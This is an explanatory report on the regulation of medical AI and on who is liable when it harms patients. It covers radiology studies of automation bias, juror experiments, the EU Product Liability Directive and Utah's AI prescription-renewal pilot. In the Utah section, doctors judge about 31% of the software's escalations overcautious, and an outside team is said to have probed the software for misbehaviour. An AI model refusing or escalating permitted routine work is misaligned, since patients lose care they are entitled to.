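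The exemption covers only advice to health care professionals, which the FDA defines to include nurses, pharmacists and other licensed practitioners as well as doctors. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers, such as a program that calculates an insulin dose for a diabetic patient, is a device function. The patient using that program is also the person affected, and no professional checks the advice before the injection. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the device rules against some patient software under its other policies.

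The four criteria leave open how strictly the FDA should treat the software it regulates. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* describes the agency's proposal to grade such devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The scale of independence runs from providing information, such as a risk score, to acting autonomously, for example by prescribing medication. Utah's waiver for AI prescription renewals is an early test of such autonomy. The FDA is also considering whether telling patients to talk to their doctor makes a program's advice any less directive. The agency states on its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing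 any change of policy.

Section 520(o) determines which software counts as a device, but not whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is liable when bad advice harms a patient. The exemption is, however, based on the assumption that the doctor will check the advice.

Health care providers have started to resist that role. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Their argument also bears on the fourth criterion, although their request concerns devices, not exempt software, and providers have an obvious interest in shifting responsibility. A doctor who receives a plain-language summary and a list of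 studies may be able to tell whether the patients in those studies resemble hers, but she can't repeat the supplier's tests to find out whether the software works.

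## Radiologists who read scans with AI advice

Researchers have tested radiologists with and without software that analyses their scans, providing evidence on whether a doctor's review of the software's advice improves the diagnosis. Other experiments have asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who overrode the software and was wrong.

### When review lowers accuracy

Suppose a system reads head scans and answers yes or no to whether there is bleeding in the brain. It is right with probability a. A radiologist reviews every answer, corrects a share d of the system's errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct answers. Their joint accuracy is:

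a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The first term counts the correct answers that she leaves alone, and the second counts the errors that she corrects.

An AI system that reads 1,000 scans with 95% accuracy makes 50 errors. A radiologist who corrects 40% of the errors and overrides 3% of the correct answers will fix 20 readings and spoil about 28. Joint accuracy is then 94.15%, worse than the system alone. If she corrects 70% of the errors instead, she fixes 35 readings and joint accuracy rises to 95.65%.

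A radiologist's review improves accuracy only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy, d is the probability that she overrides a wrong answer, and f is the probability that she overrides a right one. If the system is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. A radiologist who improves the results of the first system can therefore make the results of the second worse.

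The formula weights a missed bleed and a false alarm equally. If the first radiologist found 20 bleeds the system missed but raised 28 false alarms, most patients would probably consider that a good trade. If she instead removed 20 false alarms but dismissed 28 real bleeds, her review would be much more harmful than the small drop in accuracy suggests.

### Why good advice may not help

Experiments on many kinds of task have found that people often make a good AI system's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, a difference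 statisticians usually call small.

When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI alone was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and her colleagues illustrate this with one research team's results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is wrong.

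Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference to the results, and neither did showing how confident the AI was. This casts some doubt on the assumption behind the FDA's fourth criterion, that doctors can check advice if they know the basis for it. But the experiments varied widely, their participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and the systems they tested are now at least three years old.

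Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the source of the problem in radiology. They first released the study in 2023 and used an AI model from 2019. They asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's estimated probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital had assessed the same patients, and the researchers used their average opinion as the correct answer.

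The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its advice did not improve their average accuracy. They did take the advice into account, since seeing the AI's estimates narrowed the gap between those estimates and their own by 18.3%. The advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The clinical history, which the AI did not use, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the experts' answers.

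Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence. In simplified form, it is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + w × log(own odds)

An ideal radiologist sets both weights, b and w, to 1 and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what she already knows. Automation bias means b is larger than w. The radiologists in this experiment showed the reverse, automation neglect, by giving the AI's evidence too little weight.

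The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then reports a result that is three times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If this evidence were independent of hers, the odds would rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. But if the AI is responding only to the shadow she has already considered, she should stay at 50%. If she overlooks this overlap and gives the AI's result half the weight that independent evidence deserves, she ends up at about 63%, which is still too high.

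Automation neglect alone would only make good advice less useful. Counting the same evidence twice can turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

A hypothetical reader who combined the two sources perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so radiologists could have gained from the AI's advice. Given the mistakes radiologists actually made, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its advice. Few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, although hospitals usually deploy these systems that way.

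### When the advice is wrong

The average effect of advice is a poor guide to how often radiologists catch serious mistakes in it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this directly by giving 27 radiologists some wrong suggestions about mammograms (breast X-rays). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

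| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column corresponds to d in the formula. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. The suggestions for the last 40 mammograms were right 70% of the time. With the table's figures, the formula gives a joint accuracy of about 71% for the very experienced group and 62% for the inexperienced group. The very experienced radiologists therefore barely improved on the suggestions, and the inexperienced ones did worse than if they had accepted all of them.

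A product that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would be poor, and radiologists might soon stop trusting it. The experiment shows how readily radiologists followed a system they believed in, but not how often such errors occur in a clinic.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, found a similar effect of experience. Nine readers assessed 20 cases for cerebral aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain), with and without AI. In some cases with no aneurysm, the AI marked one. Inexperienced readers judged these cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The numbers are small, but both experiments suggest that a hospital can't assume its junior doctors will check the AI as well as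 its senior ones do.

### What radiologists do in practice

Hospital radiologists work with the same system for years and can learn how far to trust it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans. The condition kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of those treated.

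In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they don't have an independent diagnosis for each scan.

Some radiologists rejected half of all flags and others almost none. The researchers also recorded how often each radiologist moved the mouse pointer over the software's alerts, as a rough measure of engagement. One group did this for 8% of alerts and another for 45%, yet both agreed with 81% of the flagged clots. The first group seems to have mostly bypassed the alerts, while the second seems to have examined them closely.

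The number of these scans each radiologist read per month almost doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. Patient death rates hardly changed. This is reassuring, but the study hasn't yet separated the effect of the software from other changes in those years.

When the software detected a clot, it also moved the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue without anyone approving the change. This presumably helps the patient whose scan moves up, but other patients have to wait longer. A single product can thus be a decision support system for diagnosis and an autonomous system for ordering the queue.

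### The Swedish screening trial

In breast cancer screening, software can also determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, from 2024, lists three uses of AI: replacing one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram, sorting mammograms by risk, and advising the radiologist. The Swedish MASAI trial combined the last two.

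Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 under the title *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

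The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

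Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support (82 against 93). That difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it did. AI-supported screening also found a larger share of cancers, and that increase was statistically significant. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University.

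This is much better evidence about patients than an experiment with old images, because the researchers followed women for two years. It supports replacing two unaided radiologists with AI and fewer human readings. It doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. Such a trial would be hard to justify ethically, but without one, the formula's comparison between AI alone and AI reviewed by radiologists remains untested in screening.

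### How mock jurors judge an override

The radiologist who carries out a review can be sued, whether or not review helps patients. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how the AI's output affects blame. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases, including one in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers varied what participants learned about AI.

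| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI detected the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in every version, and only the information about AI changed. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, which would explain why they were more forgiving of the radiologist once they knew the AI's error rate.

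Jurors also consider whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up study of 282 people, in which the AI correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times. 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 52.9% after two.

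Reading a scan before seeing the AI's advice might help some radiologists, because one who forms her own view first may be less easily swayed by a wrong suggestion. It also leaves a record of what she thought without the advice. Such records would give investigators much of the information they lack when they judge a single past decision. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses seven clinical studies that used this order, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. But reading every scan twice takes longer, and hospitals often buy these systems to save time.

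The results of the missed-bleed experiments give radiologists a reason to report whatever the AI flags. Nobody sues when a radiologist correctly dismisses a flag, so malpractice courts hear only about the dismissals that turned out badly. Accepting a false flag may put the patient through an unnecessary scan, but that rarely leads to a large claim. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a co-author of both juror studies, says that the high legal risk of disagreeing with AI discourages radiologists from doing so, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests.

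### Advice about treatment

An earlier experiment examined treatment instead of diagnosis. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Participants read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, with higher ratings implying less risk of liability.

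In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so German doctors' opinions may be a better guide to liability there than the public's.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
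|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German doctors' rating of an accepted unusual dose. On a seven-point scale this must be a misprint, and 6.07 fits the paper's other statistics.)

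In every group, a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose seemed more reasonable than one who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose gave the doctor no clear protection, even though she then gave the standard treatment. Legal scholars had predicted that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. These results suggest that the law may not discourage them much, and that a doctor who wants to avoid blame should generally accept standard advice.

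That incentive is useful if the AI is usually right, but harmful if the doctor has good reason to think it is wrong. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor's overall risk also depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm. A doctor who is confident that the advice would injure her patient should reject it to protect herself as well as the patient.

Unlike jurors at a trial, participants in these experiments read only a short description, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. The experiments are better evidence of whether AI advice increases or reduces the blame on doctors than of how often doctors will lose.

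### Doctor, hospital and supplier

The jurors in these experiments could judge only the doctor, but a real patient may also have claims against the hospital and the supplier. To prove negligence, the patient generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused the injury as a result. *The future of artificial intelligence in medicine*, a 2022 article on Canadian law, describes that standard as what a reasonable and prudent doctor with the same specialty, training and resources would do in similar circumstances.

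According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. A doctor who carelessly follows a flawed recommendation may be negligent, just as if she had misread a test. As AI tools become more accurate and more common, ignoring them may also be negligent.

Holding doctors liable gives the person who sees the scan a reason to be careful. The main objection is that she may control little beyond her own reading of it. Suppose a radiologist dismisses a correct flag at the end of a shift in which the software has raised 60 false ones. The hospital set her workload and chose the software, and the supplier set its sensitivity. If she alone is held liable, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control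 over.

Like the bank, a hospital may have to pay for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example if it installs software that it hasn't tested on its own patients or gives its staff too little time to check the results. But the rule on employees' negligence may not cover a radiologist who works for an outside company, as many who read scans remotely do.

A claim against the supplier usually rests on product liability, the law on harm from defective products. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. Suppliers of drugs and devices can often argue that they met their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who was supposed to protect the patient. The doctor's final say can therefore help the supplier in court even if she had no practical way to detect the defect.

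One response is shared liability, in which the doctor, hospital and supplier each pay according to their contribution to the harm. This seems fair, but someone has to work out each contribution. The formulas for a user's share in a decision might help, although they require a lot of information, as the bank example showed. A patient could also face three defendants who blame one another and who each hold records the others lack.

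Enterprise liability avoids this by making one organisation pay, whichever of its staff made the mistake. In 1994 the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed in the *Harvard Law Review* that hospitals take over malpractice liability from individual doctors. The argument applies well to AI because a hospital, unlike an individual radiologist, can compare thousands of decisions, notice that radiologists are accepting false flags, and change the software or the workload. The patient also has only one defendant to sue.

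Critics of enterprise liability worry that doctors will take less care if they never pay damages. A hospital that bears all the risk may also restrict its doctors' freedom to override the system, particularly if its lawyers know about the juror studies. And a small hospital may be no better than a doctor at testing a supplier's software. It would need a right to recover money from the supplier, which would reopen the dispute over each party's share of the liability.

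### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has given patients a more direct claim against suppliers. Its Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the supplier was careless. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

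A patient will struggle to prove a defect in software she can't inspect. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and if the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. A court can also presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused her harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely.

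A supplier of defective software can't reduce a patient's award by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. If the defect and the radiologist's mistake together cause an injury, the supplier can still owe the patient full compensation, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the radiologist or hospital.

Suppliers can object that these presumptions may make them pay for injuries their software didn't cause, and that they can't control how a hospital uses it. Strict liability for missed diagnoses also gives them a reason to make software more sensitive, which reduces misses but raises more false alarms. If doctors feel they must act on every flag, patients will undergo more unnecessary tests.

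The main difficulty for patients is likely to be the meaning of "defective". All diagnostic software makes some mistakes, and a program that misses 5% of bleeds may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, particularly if radiologists miss more. The supplier also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. Software on the market before the deadline generally remains under the 1985 rules.

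The directive covers products, not medical care, so a claim against a doctor still depends on national negligence law. In the version of Bernstein's case where the AI also missed the bleed, a European patient could try to show that the software was defective. In the version where the radiologist dismissed a bleed the AI had detected, the software worked, so the patient would normally have to sue the radiologist or the hospital.

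## Utah's plan to move prescription renewals from doctors to AI

Utah has approved a pilot in which AI software from Doctronic, a New York company, renews prescriptions, mostly for people with long-term conditions. At first, the software is a decision support system, and a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If the results satisfy the state, the software will become an autonomous system that renews prescriptions by itself, and doctors will check a sample of them afterwards.

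Utah law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Since 2024, the state has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules so companies can test new systems. Doctronic's waiver is in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state announced the pilot in January 2026.

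### How the software handles a renewal

A patient first verifies her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a different dose, it passes the request to a doctor. Otherwise it asks her what she takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.

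The software then compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can also refer it to a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, though news reports give slightly lower figures. Most are common treatments, such as statins, asthma inhalers, antidepressants and contraceptives. The list also includes the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, both of which can cause serious harm if the patient's condition has changed. The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs.

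### Three phases of review

Schedule B of the agreement, which contains Doctronic's proposal, divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends each renewal directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews it later. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases are analyzed quarterly.

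On the ten-level scale, the first phase is at level 5, where the system acts only if a person approves. The second is at about level 7, where the system acts and then tells the person. In the third phase, doctors see at most one in ten of the renewals the software issues.

Suppose the software renews a blood-pressure drug for a man whose kidneys have begun to fail. In the first phase, a doctor who notices can stop the renewal. In the second, a doctor reviews the renewal later and can phone him. Because he takes the pills over 90 days, a call on the second day would prevent most of the harm, but Schedule B sets no deadline for the review. In the third phase, probably nobody would notice until he fell ill or saw another doctor.

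According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but Schedule B requires a review of all of them. The Office's director can approve changes to the schedule in writing.

Schedule B also says that each phase will have benchmarks, including how often doctors agree with the software, but it gives no percentages. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health does. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the rate at which doctors agree with Legion's software must exceed 98% on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The software renews only psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as antidepressants, and it may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives).

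Utah has since approved a third company, Nolla Health, whose software goes further by writing new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes similar stages of review.

| Company | Doctor reviews beforehand | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
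| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | A random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, every week | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Legion's software must also escalate any case with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, that could mean three working days, a long wait for a suicidal patient.

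### Who approves the renewals now

Several early reports suggested that the AI was already prescribing alone. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) described renewals "without physician involvement", though it also mentioned that doctors were reviewing the first cases. *Paging Dr. Algorithm* (Straight Arrow News) called them renewals "without human oversight". As late as July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah was letting a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor.

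The mistake is understandable, because the agreement does let the software authorise renewals, but only in a later phase. About three months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase and a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, according to an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

In July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months into the pilot, its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop. In October, doctors had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). Doctronic's software has therefore remained a decision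 support system for far longer than the early reports suggested.

The agreement's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, but it is unclear from public reports whether the state granted one. HealthDay reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the pilot after doctors criticized it and had removed two drugs from the list, but HealthDay did not mention an extension.

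### The first five months of results

The state published results from the first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of these escalations too cautious. Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

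| AI's output | Doctor's response | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends renewal | Agrees | 655 |
| Recommends renewal | Wants more information | 65 |
| Escalates | Agrees | 193 |
| Escalates | Considers it too cautious | 87 |

The doctors thus disagreed with the AI in 152 of every 1,000 cases, so their review affected what happened to patients. It is harder to tell whether the review made patients safer. When a doctor wanted more information before a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually thought the AI was right. If approval by either doctor counts as agreement, the rate of agreement with the AI's recommendations rises from 91% to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare.

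The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, which could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors approved, they might have objected to some.

Neither figure would meet Legion's first threshold of more than 98%. The comparison is rough, because Doctronic's software covers many more conditions and the two companies may count agreement differently. But Doctronic has no threshold of its own, so the state can treat its 91% as a success or as a reason to wait.

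### What agreement with doctors can show

Agreement is a reasonable first test because doctors can quickly find recommendations that look wrong, and the state can study those cases closely. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement, and it rated none of the cases it reported in the first three months worse than "minor-to-moderate". The state had also received no reports of serious safety incidents.

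The test's main weakness is that the doctor sees the AI's recommendation before judging the renewal. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. If Utah's doctors do the same, their approval of a bad renewal will count as agreement with the AI.

The doctor also works from the information the AI has collected. The man with failing kidneys might tell the software that his last blood test was normal, without mentioning that it was three years ago. If the software doesn't ask for the date, the doctor may approve the renewal for the same reason the software recommended it. Their agreement would not show that his answers were complete.

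Access to his medical record could reveal the missing test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether Doctronic should need access to records from a patient's regular doctor, and compares this with what doctors normally know when they renew a prescription. Slides from the State of Utah list stronger health-record requirements among later improvements to the pilot.

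The reviewing doctors in the published data work for Doctronic, which benefits if their agreement with the software allows the company to reduce their role. Even honest reviewers may hesitate to object in borderline cases. A strict threshold makes this problem worse. If Legion's reviewers know that a fifth disagreement would keep the software in its first phase, they have a reason to let a doubtful case pass.

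The number of cases is also too small to detect rare harm. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, the first 250 renewals have a 78% chance of containing no such mistake, and the first 1,250 have a 29% chance. Even the agreement rate is uncertain, because software that doctors would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of passing Legion's 98% test by luck.

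In a better test, doctors would decide some cases from the patient's full medical record before seeing the AI's recommendation. The state could also test the doctors with recommendations it knows are wrong. Utah has started an independent evaluation of the pilot. An outside team has also tried to make the software misbehave and found possible weaknesses, though the state considers harm to ordinary patients unlikely.

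Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the software to approve more renewals after doctors found some escalations too cautious. Any change to the software would make the earlier results less useful, and after this one the 91% agreement rate would describe an older, more cautious version. An adjustment that approves the 87 requests in the last row of the table might also approve some of the 193 that doctors thought the software was right to escalate.

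### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after the software was in use. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. Without one, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

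The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch and that the Board's role was only advisory. The department said it would not suspend the pilot because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so patients already received the normal standard of care.

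This argument was a good answer to the claim that the pilot was dangerous in April, but it is a weak defence of the later phases because it relies on the review that the pilot is meant to remove. The state said it would require consistent safety in each phase before starting the next. The remaining disagreement is therefore about what evidence would be good enough, and the published agreement rates do not settle that.

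Doctronic argues that critics compare its software with an ideal doctor. In its proposal, the company says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that software that asks the same questions every time could be more thorough. In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, the founders said "the status quo is the biggest risk". They claim that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed.

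Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle himself attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, and that figure includes patients who can't afford the drug. After three months, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's comparison with ordinary care is the right one, but nobody has yet published results of such a comparison for this pilot.

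Doctors' organisations have continued to object. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state has since set up a working group with the Board. Nolla met the Board before its pilot was approved, and a doctor chosen by the Board will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions.

### Who answers for a harmful renewal

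Under the waiver, Utah's licensing division will not penalise Doctronic for letting unlicensed software renew prescriptions, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The agreement does not waive any legal remedy for an injured patient, who can still sue Doctronic.

Doctronic may also need federal clearance, because Utah can't waive federal law and the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device function. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the FDA declined to comment in January and said the matter was outside its remit.

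The agreement also protects some doctors from professional discipline. Prescriptions normally name the prescriber, and Doctronic can keep a doctor's name on renewals that the software issues. The licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if he relies on the AI and has no direct contact with the patient. This protection may not cover the reviewers in the first phase, because they also review and approve the renewals.

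In the later phases, a patient could therefore receive a prescription in the name of a doctor who has never seen her request. The division would not punish him for it, but the agreement does not stop her from suing him. If a court held him liable for an error, he would be close to a moral crumple zone, since he had no chance to prevent it. If the court did not, she would learn little from his name on the label about who made the decision. Doctronic would be the more obvious defendant because it built the software, chose which doctors would review its work, and profits from each renewal.

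Doctronic must also indemnify the two state offices that signed the agreement, covering their costs if someone brings a claim against them over its renewals. This protects the state's budget but doesn't ensure that an injured patient gets paid.

According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic has secured malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor. An ordinary malpractice policy covers a professional whose carelessness injures a patient. Software can't be sued, so this policy presumably pays when Doctronic is liable for a renewal that a careful doctor would not have issued. That standard could help an injured patient, because other doctors could testify that they would have asked for a blood test before renewing the prescription, and she would not have to find the fault in the software.

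An insurance policy is a contract between the company and its insurer, so it doesn't affect which standard a court will apply. Its limits and exclusions determine how much of a claim the insurer will pay. The agreement requires Doctronic to have enough financial resources to operate responsibly, but doesn't require insurance or set a minimum amount of cover. If Doctronic dropped its policy or ran out of money, a patient could win her case and receive nothing. But the insurer does have a reason to watch the error rate, since it loses money when patients are harmed.

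In *JAMA Health Forum*, Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello criticised the agreement as murky about Doctronic's accountability when prescribing errors injure patients, TechTarget reports. The text supports her criticism, because it preserves any existing legal remedies, but no settled law covers a prescription that no person wrote. Utah could have required Doctronic to accept the same liability as a doctor for every renewal its software issues. Injured patients would then not have to establish first whether their case involves a negligent doctor, a careless company or a defective product.

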